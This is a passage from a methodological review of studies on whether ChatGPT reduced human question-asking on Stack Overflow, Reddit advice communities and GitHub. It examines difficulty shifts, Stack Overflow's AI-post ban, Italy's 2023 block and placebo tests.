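Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost the opposite. Posting fell least among first-time posters, by 8%. It fell by 22% both among people with 1 to 10 earlier posts and among those with 11 to 100, and by 15% among those with more than 100. They noted the conflict with Burtch and colleagues and called for more research to resolve it.

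Both findings could be correct, because much of the conflict probably comes from how each paper defines a new user. Burtch and colleagues measured the age in days of the account behind each question and found that the average rose after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the author's earlier posts. If a student opened an account in October 2022, asked five questions by December and then switched to ChatGPT, her departure would raise the average account age, so Burtch and colleagues would see the loss of a newer user. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues would see a loss among people with 1 to 10 earlier posts. Someone who registered in 2015 but asked a first question in February 2023 would have an old account and no earlier posts.

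The average account age could also have risen because people with older accounts asked more questions, or because fewer people registered. Fewer registrations seems unlikely to be the main reason. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) reports no significant fall in sign-ups immediately after the release, though they dipped in February 2023 and recovered in April.

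Another difference is that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues combined questions and answers. People with more than 10 earlier posts cut back more on answering than on asking, whereas those with 1 to 10 cut back on both to a similar extent. The two studies' findings are therefore closer than they appear, because the decline in questions alone should be more concentrated among people with few earlier posts, many of whom probably have young accounts.

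The comparison groups may explain some of the remaining gap. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared each experience group with the same group on the two mathematics sites and the Russian edition of Stack Overflow. If newcomers to those sites also turned to ChatGPT, this comparison would understate the fall among new users on Stack Overflow. For example, a 20% fall in first posts on Stack Overflow would look like 8% if first posts had fallen by 13% on the other sites. The year-earlier comparison avoids this problem, but it includes the effect of anything else that kept newcomers away from Stack Overflow that winter.

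Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, grouped people by how often they had asked questions in the past. On Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, questions from casual users fell by about 18%. Frequent askers cut back less, according to Rotterdam School of Management's (2025) account of the research. These results don't necessarily support Burtch and colleagues, because casual users aren't necessarily new and may have had accounts for ten years.

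InfrastructureNews (2026) reports that Kenny Ching, a business researcher in Auckland, found that Stack Overflow's most experienced users, those with high reputation scores, had been withdrawing from the site at a faster rate since 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so some of the change may have begun before its release.

### What account histories could settle

Kim and colleagues followed 926,739 accounts that had posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release. They defined habitual askers as people with at least ten posts, of which 80% or more were questions. At the release, this group's weekly average dropped by 0.054 questions per person, about 3% of its level a year earlier, and then continued to drift down. Habitual answerers asked about as many questions as before but wrote fewer answers.

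These averages appear to cover only people who posted in a given week. If so, they can mislead, because someone who left altogether would not lower them. Habitual askers wrote more answers per person after the release, but the number who answered at all fell from 7,308 in the year before to 3,413 in the year after. Many of those who stopped had written few answers, so their departure helped to raise the average. Some would have stopped anyway, but without an earlier cohort for comparison, we cannot know how many.

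A better test would take everyone who asked a question in the six months before ChatGPT's release and sort them by account age and number of earlier posts. Researchers would count how many asked again in the next six months, then repeat the count for earlier years, when many people also stopped after one question. They would need to count first-time askers separately because they have no history to follow. The same counts on the mathematics sites would show whether newcomers disappeared there too.

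Account histories could also test the explanation based on social ties. If it is right, people who had repeatedly exchanged replies with the same users should have kept posting more than others who had been equally active on the same topics. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect such histories on Reddit because their sample includes grief and crisis communities, where tracking individual accounts could identify people. Programming communities are less sensitive, but matching a person's Stack Overflow and Reddit accounts would be hard, so a survey may be the best way to learn how many people moved from one to the other.

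## Which questions left Stack Overflow

If programmers stopped posting because ChatGPT could answer their questions, the questions it answered best should have disappeared first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Myokyung Han and three colleagues looked for this pattern in Python questions from November 2020 to November 2025. They found that the share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it. The share of intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, while that of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

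The researchers conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while more complex knowledge persists. Their data support the first claim well, but the second is doubtful because advanced questions can make up a larger share of a site even as they become much rarer.

### Sorting 54,600 questions by difficulty

Four trained annotators rated 324 randomly chosen questions as basic, intermediate or advanced, using a rubric from earlier research. All four agreed on 124 of them. Han and colleagues used these 124 to check Qwen3, an open-weight language model, and then used it to rate 54,600 Python questions, 30 for each day of the study. A second language model gave similar results.

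The annotators disagreed about the other 200 questions, so the check covers only the clear cases. Mistakes that stay the same from year to year would matter little here, but some could have become more frequent. Qwen3 might rate a question as advanced because it is long or concerns an unfamiliar library, and both kinds of question became more common after 2022. Sampling error is a smaller problem. Each week's shares come from 210 questions, which gives the final 53.8% a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

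As a second measure of difficulty, the researchers calculated the cyclomatic complexity of the code in each question. This counts the points where a program can take different paths, such as a condition or a loop. Average complexity for Python was steady in the year before ChatGPT's release and then began to rise. Across 13 languages, complexity ended about 4.9% above its earlier trend.

Code complexity rose only slightly while the share of advanced questions more than tripled. The two measures need not match, since three lines of code can contain a subtle problem and a long list of conditions can be easy to follow. Some of the more complex code may also have come from AI tools. The rise in code complexity is therefore evidence that questions became more advanced, but it is a poor measure of how much.

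The researchers used a Chow test to look for a break in each series. The test compares how well one straight line fits all the weeks with how well separate lines fit the weeks before and after ChatGPT's release. All three difficulty levels and code complexity showed a statistically significant break. But the test cannot date the break precisely, because separate lines split at the release would also fit better than one line if the change had begun in mid-2023. The standard test also assumes that each week is independent of the last, which makes it too likely to find a break.

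### A larger share of far fewer questions

Stack Overflow received about 108,600 questions in November 2022 and 3,900 in December 2025. The table shows how many of each kind there would have been if the Python shares held for the whole site. This is only an illustration, because Han and colleagues did not rate questions about other languages.

| Difficulty | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
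|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,400 | 260 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 57,900 | 1,370 | −98% |
| Advanced | 16,300 | 2,100 | −87% |

The columns do not add up exactly to the site's totals, probably because some of the published shares are averages and others come from single weeks.

On these figures, advanced questions fell by 87% while their share of all questions more than tripled. Even if Qwen3 had misrated the later questions and all 3,900 in December 2025 were advanced, that would still be 76% fewer than the 16,300 advanced questions three years earlier.

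Some of this loss would have happened without ChatGPT. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year, as they were just before its release, and 15% of them had still been advanced, there would have been about 10,000 advanced questions in December 2025. The illustrative figure of 2,100 is 79% lower.

Han and colleagues estimate that questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below their earlier trend by the end of the study. Combined with the rise in the advanced share, this would put advanced questions only 28% below trend, a much smaller loss than 79%. However, the site's monthly total had fallen by 96%. If questions about the 30 languages fell as fast, their earlier trend must already have pointed to a fall of about 82% in three years. That is far steeper than the decline before ChatGPT, so 79% seems more believable.

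Hard questions held up better than easy ones. In the illustration, advanced questions in late 2025 were at 13% of their earlier number and basic questions at 0.7%, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Anything that removed the same proportion of both kinds would leave this ratio unchanged, so the comparison is in effect a difference-in-differences between types of question.

It is less clear where the people with advanced questions went. Newer models could probably answer many of those questions. But as experienced users stopped answering, someone with a hard problem also had less reason to post it, even if no chatbot could solve it. That would not be displacement, because the person would have lost human help without getting AI help instead.

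### Topics with plenty of training data

Han and colleagues also sorted questions by data availability, meaning how much text about a subject a model could have learned from. They could not measure this directly, so they used the number of Stack Overflow questions on each subject before ChatGPT's release. This is a reasonable proxy because developers commonly trained language models on the site's posts at the time.

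A topic-modelling program sorted the Python questions into 50 topics. The researchers called the ten most common "data-rich" and the ten least common "data-scarce". The data-rich topics included loops and the numerical library NumPy, and the data-scarce ones included software testing and the data-processing system Kafka. At the start, data-rich topics made up about 35% of questions and data-scarce topics about 8%. After ChatGPT's release, the data-rich share fell and the data-scarce share rose.

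Topics chosen for their past popularity may appear to decline even without AI, because a topic that is unusually popular in one period will often be less popular in the next. The researchers therefore repeated the topic analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. Like a placebo date, this check makes chance or ordinary changes in fashion a less likely explanation. They did not check whether difficulty had also been stable, which they could do by running the AI annotator on the earlier questions.

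Part of the gain for data-scarce subjects comes from new technology. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew almost nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total. It had been rare because few people had built anything with OpenAI's models. AI created these questions, so their growth is weak evidence of whether people still take older, obscure problems to other people.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) gives examples of questions posted between July 2024 and July 2025. One is about why LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, failed to resume properly after an interruption. Others are about common set-up errors or how to sort alphanumeric values, so some people were still asking other people about problems that a chatbot could easily have solved.

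### A smaller shift in the first six months

Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, studied question difficulty in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. They used 2.6 million questions from the two years up to May 2023 and, like Burtch and colleagues, compared the site with itself a year earlier. They repeated the comparison for 151 overlapping one-month periods to see how the effect developed.

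To rate difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. LeetCode labels each exercise easy, medium or hard. The classifier performed almost perfectly on the test set, but this may be misleading because each exercise appeared four times, with solutions in four programming languages. If the researchers split these examples at random, nearly every exercise in the test set also appeared in the training set in another language. LeetCode's tidy puzzles also differ from the broken code and confusing error messages that people bring to Stack Overflow.

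By May 2023, the classifier's average probability that a question was of medium difficulty had risen by 4% of a standard deviation for Python, 7% for web development and 11% for Java. These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, the Java increase would mean that a random question from after the release scored higher than one from before it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. The average probability that a question was easy fell, and the probability that it was hard did not change consistently.

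Questions also became longer, from about 39 lines to 43.5. A longer question isn't necessarily a harder one, because someone who has already tried ChatGPT may paste in its failed suggestions. Gallea found that questions also became more complex and better documented, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

These results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, who found a large rise in advanced questions and a fall in intermediate ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the studies' different lengths. For popular Python tags, Han and colleagues estimate that the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week after ChatGPT's release. That adds up to about 3 points in six months and 20 in three years. Models also improved over those years, so we might expect easy questions to leave first and intermediate ones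 to follow.

The warning about shares also applies to Helic and Santos's result, which describes the average question. The site was losing questions quickly at the time, and the average shifted so little that the number of medium questions probably fell too.

### Casual and regular askers

Quinn and Gutt found the largest fall in questions among casual users. In their difference-in-differences analysis of 4.9 million questions from 49 Stack Exchange communities, casual users' remaining questions became more complex and more novel. Questions from intensive and top users, who had asked more often, did not change in either respect.

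Rotterdam School of Management, where both researchers work, quotes them as suggesting that casual users take easier questions to ChatGPT and save complex ones for people. Committed users may keep asking on Stack Overflow even when a chatbot could answer, because they care more about taking part in the community.

The average question can become harder even if nobody asks harder questions. Suppose casual users ask 100 questions, 33 of them basic. If they take 18 of the basic ones to ChatGPT instead, 82 questions remain, 15 of them basic, and the basic share drops from 33% to 18%. This could happen because each person stops posting a few easy questions, or because people with only easy questions leave altogether. A group average does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for human contact because people who leave stop asking others for help entirely, while people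 who post fewer easy questions still ask about some of their problems.

Kim and colleagues found that habitual answerers increasingly asked about new and emerging topics. This seems to conflict with Quinn and Gutt's result for committed users, but the two studies define commitment differently. Kim and colleagues' answerers had written at least ten posts in a year, at least 80% of them answers, whereas Quinn and Gutt consider only questions. Someone who wrote 50 answers and asked two questions would count as highly active in Kim and colleagues' study but could well be a casual user in Quinn and Gutt's. Some of the casual users whose questions became more novel may therefore have been experts who rarely needed help.

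### Dose and response

If AI caused the decline, the losses should be largest where a model could most easily replace a human answer. The losses were larger for basic questions than for advanced ones. They were also larger for popular programming languages than for obscure ones, a pattern the four-site study found too.

This pattern makes several other explanations less convincing. Programmers tired of rude moderators would have had reason to take their advanced questions elsewhere too. A general decline in the site's popularity should have affected all kinds of questions, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

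But the questions ChatGPT answered best were also the most likely to have an answer on Stack Overflow already. Moderators close such questions as duplicates, and people who expect this may not bother to post. Others may find the old answer through a search engine first. As the archive grew, both effects would have reduced the number of easy questions about popular subjects even without AI. A fall in the number of people learning to program would have had a similar effect, because beginners ask many of the easy questions about Python.

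Timing helps to separate these explanations from AI. The archive had been growing since 2008, so duplicates and search should have reduced the basic share gradually, without a particular change in late 2022. But the extra fall after ChatGPT's release was 20 points, most of the total drop of about 27. Stricter moderation could explain the faster fall only if it began at about the same time. Deleted questions probably don't explain it. If moderators delete mostly easy questions, the early years should look harder than they were, which would hide part of the shift.

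Easy questions about obscure subjects offer a more direct test of whether AI caused the shift. An expert can answer them quickly, but early versions of ChatGPT were trained on little text about those subjects. If AI did cause the shift, the share of basic questions should have fallen much less for obscure subjects than for popular ones. If moderators had become stricter about easy questions in general, it should have fallen for both.

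Han and colleagues made this comparison using the most and least common 20% of Python tags. They conclude that easy questions declined almost entirely in data-rich subjects, because the change for rare tags was not statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost the same. The weekly trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points for common tags and 0.11 for rare ones.

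The rare tags made up only about 0.2% of all tags on questions at the start of the study. The weekly sample had 210 questions with at most five tags each, so only about two questions a week could have had a rare tag. That is far too few to show whether the share of basic questions fell less for obscure subjects. Rating every question with a rare tag, instead of 30 Python questions a day, would test this better.

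## Bans on ChatGPT: Stack Overflow's rule and Italy's block

If ChatGPT took questions away from Stack Overflow, some of them should come back when people lose access to the chatbot. Layoffs, strict moderation and a growing archive of old answers might explain a fall in questions, but not a sudden rise on the day a government blocks ChatGPT. A ban also has a sharper start than a launch, because people lose access all at once, whereas they took up ChatGPT over months.

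Researchers have studied two bans. In December 2022, Stack Overflow banned its users from posting text written by ChatGPT. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT across the country. Only the Italian ban made ChatGPT harder to reach. Programmers could still ask ChatGPT for help under Stack Overflow's rule, so the rule mainly tests how people give help rather than whether they seek it.

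### Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts

Stack Overflow's moderators announced the ban within days of ChatGPT's release. In a notice quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, they complained of thousands of AI-written answers. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer carefully to tell that it was bad, and the volunteers could not keep up. The Decoder reported that the ban covered the whole site except the "about me" text in user profiles.

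Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Impact*, compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community for general programming questions, using difference-in-differences with user fixed effects. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone relative to those on AskProgramming, and received more upvotes. The wording of questions did not change detectably. People posted fewer questions and answers, and there seemed to be fewer first-time contributors.

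Some of these changes may be very small. In the checks in the paper's online appendix, votes rose by between 0.4 and 0.8 per answer. In one check, answer length rose by 0.37, which is less than half a word if the unit is words. In one analysis of posting, the baseline falls were 0.08 answers and 0.007 questions per user per week, and answers fell more among users with high reputation scores. In another check, on a much smaller sample, the fall in answers was still clear, but the fall in questions was not statistically significant.

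### Separating the ban from the launch

Because the ban followed ChatGPT's release so closely, any "before" period longer than a few days comes mostly from a time when nobody had ChatGPT. The whole "after" period comes from a time when almost everybody could use it. What the researchers measured is therefore

effect of the ban + (effect of the launch on Stack Overflow − effect of the launch on AskProgramming)

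The part in brackets is zero only if the launch affected both sites equally. It probably didn't affect the number of posts equally, since Burtch and colleagues found that posts fell on Stack Overflow that winter but not on Reddit. A comparison between the two platforms would have shown a fall on Stack Overflow even if the moderators had not banned ChatGPT.

The fall in questions is a reason to suspect ChatGPT's launch rather than the ban. Someone with a broken program could ask the chatbot to fix it instead of posting a question, while a rule against posting AI-written text gave them little reason not to ask. The fall in answers is also hard to explain by the ban alone. AI-written answers had existed for only a few days, so removing them could not have pushed the total far below its level before ChatGPT. The ban may have discouraged some people who feared a false accusation, but the paper's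 comparison cannot separate that effect from the launch's.

The changes in writing style are open to a similar objection. In *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, Helic and Santos attribute longer answers to ChatGPT's launch, without using the ban. The harder questions that remained would have needed longer answers. Borwankar and colleagues found that questions did not change, which counts against this explanation but conflicts with Helic and Santos's results. AI-written answers may also have spread on AskProgramming, which would make Stack Overflow's answers look better by comparison.

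To address this last problem, Borwankar and colleagues asked 440 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to imagine answering a question on a forum that had banned generative AI. Participants rated how their behaviour would change on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they expected to put in more effort (0.62), be friendlier (0.38) and show slightly deeper knowledge (0.11). The researchers interpret this as "compensatory knowledge signaling", in which people who feel that AI threatens their standing as experts try harder to show what they know. But participants compared a forum with AI to one without it, so many could probably guess which answer the researchers expected. People's predictions about their behaviour on an imaginary forum are also weak evidence of what Stack Overflow's volunteers did.

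### Answering with ChatGPT's help

Shan and Qiu (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users’ Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, studied people who used ChatGPT to write answers on Stack Overflow. Their difference-in-differences analysis found that AI use was associated with more answers per person, and that the answers were shorter and easier to read. Alsup (2025), in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*, puts the increase at almost 17% more answers a day and the reduction in length at about 23%. Multiplying the two (1.17 × 0.77) suggests that these users wrote about 10% fewer words in total. The increase in answers was smaller among people who used AI intensively, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the mental effort of checking its output.

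This fits the changes in style after the ban. People wrote shorter, simpler answers with AI, and longer, more complex ones after Stack Overflow prohibited it. But the two results don't independently confirm each other, because both come from one site over much the same period. People also chose whether to use ChatGPT. Someone who was unusually keen to answer questions that winter might have tried ChatGPT for the same reason, and a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute the extra answers to AI.

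The average number of answers per ChatGPT user can rise while the site's total falls. This would happen if most volunteers did not use ChatGPT and enough of them left. It is also unclear whether the extra answers were human help, since some people may have done little more than paste in a chatbot's reply, and some of that text stayed online despite the ban.

### Italy's block in April 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. Pollicino and De Gregorio, in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, describe Italy as the first Western country to block it and criticise the lack of coordination within Europe. Because of that lack of coordination, programmers in France, Spain and Austria kept their access, so researchers could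 use them as a comparison group. The Garante lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

The block also avoids the main problem with Stack Overflow's rule, which is that its effects are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT had been available for four months when Italy blocked it, so the launch cannot explain a change that began in April and occurred only in Italy.

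Borwankar and colleagues used Italy's block to check their results and report that contributors changed how they wrote answers in broadly the same way as after Stack Overflow's ban. This makes it more likely that the change in style was a response to losing AI. A more useful measure of displacement would be how many questions Italians asked other people during those four weeks, compared with people in neighbouring countries.

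### Italian programmers on GitHub

The most detailed evidence on the block concerns programmers' work on GitHub, and its best-known result is out of date. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that other people can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The main results included 16 effects, covering four measures, two groups of users and two periods, and this was the only statistically significant one. At the 5% level, we should expect about one significant result in 16 by chance even if the block had no effect.

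The researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April, stopping before the Easter holiday. Across all users, the block had no clear effect on whether someone produced anything on a given day.

Less experienced users, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something, compared with an average of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But they accept that ChatGPT may simply have distracted these users.

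Users as a whole closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for changes). The daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. This result is fragile, because the researchers had only eight days of data and gave Italy and the comparison countries separate time trends. When they left the trends out, the fall in closed issues disappeared for users as a whole, and a rise in overall output became statistically significant. Two placebo tests, one about a week earlier and one before Easter 2022, mostly found no effect.

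None of this shows whether programmers turned back to each other, but one measure in the study comes close. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user commented on an issue or on somebody's code, which is how people on GitHub usually discuss problems. If Italians had replaced ChatGPT with help from other programmers, we might expect more comments. The estimated change was only 0.06 percentage points, on an average of 6.4%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 14%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate return to human help.

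### Getting around the block

Many Italians looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. Using a form of synthetic control, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and 21 points higher on average over the week. They also found that about 9% more Italians connected to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block.

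These figures do not show how many people regained access, because some who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. During the block, programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that completes code as they write it. The study therefore measures the effect of making one AI tool less convenient for some people. Losing AI altogether could have a considerably larger effect.

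### What four weeks can show about habits

Even a large displacement effect might be hard to detect from Italy's block, because the block was short and people could get around it. Suppose Italians would have asked 100 questions a week on a forum if ChatGPT had never existed, but were asking only 85 by March 2023. Suppose also that half of the people behind the 15 missing questions get around the block, and a third of the rest go back to the forum within the month, while the others wait, search for old answers or work the problem out alone. The forum would gain 2.5 questions a week, a rise of 3%. Ordinary variation in one country's questions could hide a change of that size, particularly since Easter fell during the block.

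People may also be slower to return to a forum than they were to leave it. Someone who stopped visiting in December has lost touch with its regular members and may expect the chatbot to be back soon. The volunteers who used to answer may have left as well, and since most of them lived outside Italy, a block there gave them no reason to come back. So even a fully enforced block in one country could not recreate the forum as it was before ChatGPT.

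A clear rise in questions from Italy alone would have been strong evidence of displacement, because few other causes would produce it. The absence of a rise is much weaker evidence against displacement, since it would mainly suggest that people do not go back to asking each other within a few weeks. The result might differ for people who relied on an AI every day for company, as some did with companion chatbots that were later withdrawn.

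### Outages

ChatGPT sometimes stops working for an hour or more, which offers another way to study what people do without it. These outages come without warning and affect users in many countries at once. They also recur, so a coincidence on one day matters less. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, used OpenAI's incident reports to identify 21 full outages during American stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell during outages, especially for companies that had just published news, which suggests that a significant number of investors were relying on ChatGPT.

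Nobody appears to have published a sound study of whether people ask each other for more help during a ChatGPT outage. It would be fairly easy to compare the number of forum questions in those hours with the same hours in other weeks, but heavy use may cause some outages, and programmers might be posting more than usual at such times anyway. Someone who expects ChatGPT to return within the hour also has little reason to write a question for strangers, who might take longer than that to reply. People are more likely to ask a colleague during an outage, which leaves no public record.

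## Advice communities on Reddit

Programmers were among the first heavy users of ChatGPT, which was good at programming from the start. Reddit users also ask for help with leases, rashes, tax forms and engine noises. Researchers disagree about whether ChatGPT reduced the number of these requests.

Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People’s Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, estimated that posts in Reddit advice communities fell by 8.3% after ChatGPT's release. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, found no significant overall fall in a community for students preparing for an exam. Ibrahim and Zaki (September 2026), who had by far the best comparison group of the three studies, found a small rise that could easily be due to chance.

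### The 8.3% fall

Gao and Hahn's paper describes work in progress, and they still plan a second analysis of existing data and a laboratory experiment. Ibrahim and Zaki list it among the studies that compare affected communities with their own past rather than with less exposed communities over the same months. If they are right, the 8.3% figure includes the effect of anything else that changed on Reddit that winter.

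A summary of an earlier stage of the project, published by the National University of Singapore, covers 20 communities. Both posts and comments fell after ChatGPT's release. In health and wellness communities, posts fell less than elsewhere and comments fell more. People may have been reluctant to trust a chatbot with a medical problem, which would explain the smaller drop in posts. It is harder to see why ChatGPT would have made other people less willing to reply.

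### Students preparing for the SAT

Koonchanok used an interrupted time series to study posts made between August 2021 and July 2024 on r/Sat, a community for people preparing for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Keywords and a text classifier identified 13,476 posts asking for an explanation of a particular test question and 20,897 asking for advice on strategy, such as how to plan revision. About 8,300 other posts were too ambiguous to sort.

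Requests for explanations were already falling by about 1.7% a month before ChatGPT's release. At the release they dropped by a further 7%, which was not statistically significant. But the p-value of 0.29 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19% to a rise of 7%. A fall of the size Gao and Hahn report is well within that interval, so the two studies don't really conflict.

The results also differ by subject. Requests to explain maths questions dropped by 14% at the release, then gradually returned to their earlier trend over about nine months. Requests about writing questions did not change clearly at the release but declined faster afterwards. Requests about reading showed no clear change at the release or afterwards. Requests for strategy advice had been slowly declining, but by mid-2024 there were more than twice as many as the old trend implied.

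Koonchanok concludes that AI did not displace help from other students and may have shifted their questions towards planning. The drop in maths is some evidence of displacement, though it may have been temporary. In research that Koonchanok cites, ChatGPT solved roughly 70% of SAT-style maths problems, so some students may have tried it, found too many mistakes and gone back to asking people.

The SAT itself also changed during the study. The College Board replaced the paper test with a digital one in March 2023 outside the United States and in March 2024 inside it. The unfamiliar format gave students good reason to ask about strategy. The digital test also merged reading and writing into one section, which may have changed the words students used for writing questions, and therefore how the keywords sorted them. A comparison with r/ACT, a community for a rival admissions test, would help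 separate the effect of the new format from that of AI. Koonchanok suggests studying r/ACT, but to see whether the findings hold for other tests.

The study also has only 16 months of data from before the release, so only August to November appear twice. That is little data for estimating both the long-term trend and the school-year cycle.

### Advice communities compared with hobby communities

Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational communities, including r/legaladvice, r/AskDocs, r/MechanicAdvice, r/personalfinance and r/excel, with 90 hobby communities, including r/knitting, r/Bonsai, r/lego and r/birding. They assigned every community to a group before calculating any results. They then kept only those founded by the end of 2017 that had complete records and at least 100 posts in a typical month.

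The idea is that a chatbot cannot take the place of people admiring one another's bonsai trees, but a Reddit outage, a redesign or a surge of new users should affect both groups of communities. For each group, the researchers compared monthly posts from December 2022 to May 2023 with those from the same months a year earlier. Using the same months removes the effect of holidays and the tax season, and stopping in May avoids the protests of June 2023.

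Posts in the informational communities rose by 0.050 log points, or 5.1%, relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.034 to +0.135, or from a fall of about 3.4% to a rise of 14%. The interval excludes a fall of 8.3%. It also excludes falls as large as the 14% in Xue and colleagues' later study of Stack Overflow, the 18.2% among Quinn and Gutt's casual users and the 25% in the four-site comparison. It includes the 2.6% fall that Xue and colleagues first reported.

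The informational communities varied widely around the average. When Ibrahim and Zaki left out one at a time, their estimates ranged from +0.035 to +0.071. If all the communities are weighted equally, that range implies that one gained about 50% relative to the hobby group and another lost nearly 40%. Ibrahim and Zaki make no claims about individual communities, so we don't know which ones these were or whether ChatGPT contributed to the changes.

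### Sixty-six dates when nothing happened

Ibrahim and Zaki checked for parallel trends by repeating the calculation at earlier placebo dates.

The researchers calculate the difference-in-differences for 66 imaginary ChatGPT release dates, one for each month from January 2017 to June 2022. For an imaginary release at the start of December 2018, for example, the "after" period is December 2018 to May 2019, and the "before" period is the same months a year earlier.

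The average of the 66 results shows how fast the groups usually diverge, and their spread shows how much the estimate varies in ordinary years.

| | Estimate at the real release | Average of 66 placebo dates | Range of placebo estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational communities | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 |
| Curiosity communities | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 |

The average for the informational communities is almost zero, so they and the hobby communities had followed similar trends over the years, which is good evidence for the comparison. A direct comparison between informational and emotional-support communities failed the same check, and the researchers drew no conclusions from it.

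The 66 results are far from independent, because two neighbouring dates share ten of their twelve months. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also looked at the five December dates alone, which overlap much less. Their average was again close to zero, at +0.011.

### The curiosity communities

The second row of the table shows what can go wrong without placebo dates. Ibrahim and Zaki grouped six communities under low-stakes curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and r/askscience. A chatbot seems an ideal replacement for these communities. After ChatGPT's release, their posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). A researcher who stopped there would have found a large, statistically significant effect where theory predicted one.

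But all 66 placebo estimates were also negative, averaging −0.197 log points. For at least five years before ChatGPT's release, the curiosity communities had been losing about 18% of their posts a year relative to the hobby communities. The fall at the release exceeded the placebo average by only about 0.006 log points.

The p-value was low because the gap between the two groups had changed by more than chance would explain. But a low p-value does not show that the gap would have stayed the same without ChatGPT.

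This does not prove that ChatGPT had no effect on curiosity questions. The researchers calculated that they could detect only a departure of at least 0.090 log points, or about 9%, from the old trend, so they could have missed an extra loss of 8.3%. The group is also not uniform, since it includes r/whatisthisthing, where members post photographs of mysterious objects, and ChatGPT could not read images until late 2023. Finally, the calculation assumes that the old decline would have continued at the same pace. If search engines had caused that decline and had already drawn away most of the questions they could answer, it might have slowed in 2023 without ChatGPT. In that case, ChatGPT would have caused part of the 18.3%.

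Ibrahim and Zaki conclude more broadly that community types on Reddit were diverging at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The concern is fair for studies of Reddit but applies less well to those of Stack Overflow, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed for separate trends on each site, and Burtch and colleagues' comparison with the previous year cancels out a steady decline.

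### How small a decline the study can exclude

Before looking at the data, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their design could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more. The finished study excludes any fall of more than 3.4%, partly because the margin of error was smaller than they had planned for and partly because the estimate happened to be positive. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the same margin of error would have excluded only falls of more than about 8%.

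The 3.4% figure therefore depends on what caused the extra 5%. If informational communities gained 5% that winter for reasons unrelated to AI, ChatGPT could have caused a loss of several per cent without the total falling.

Other events could explain the result. Layoffs at technology companies gave people reason to post in r/careerguidance and r/resumes. Interest rates had risen sharply, which matters to members of r/RealEstate and r/personalfinance. Members of r/StudentLoans were waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on President Biden's plan to cancel some of their debt. The estimate stayed positive whichever community the researchers removed, so no single community produced the result, but an unsettled economy would have affected several at once.

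Posting in the hobby communities may also have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Many people took up baking, houseplants or sewing during the pandemic, and some had probably lost interest by early 2023. A resulting drop in hobby posts would make informational communities look better by comparison. The placebo dates are only partly reassuring, because most of them fall before or during the pandemic.

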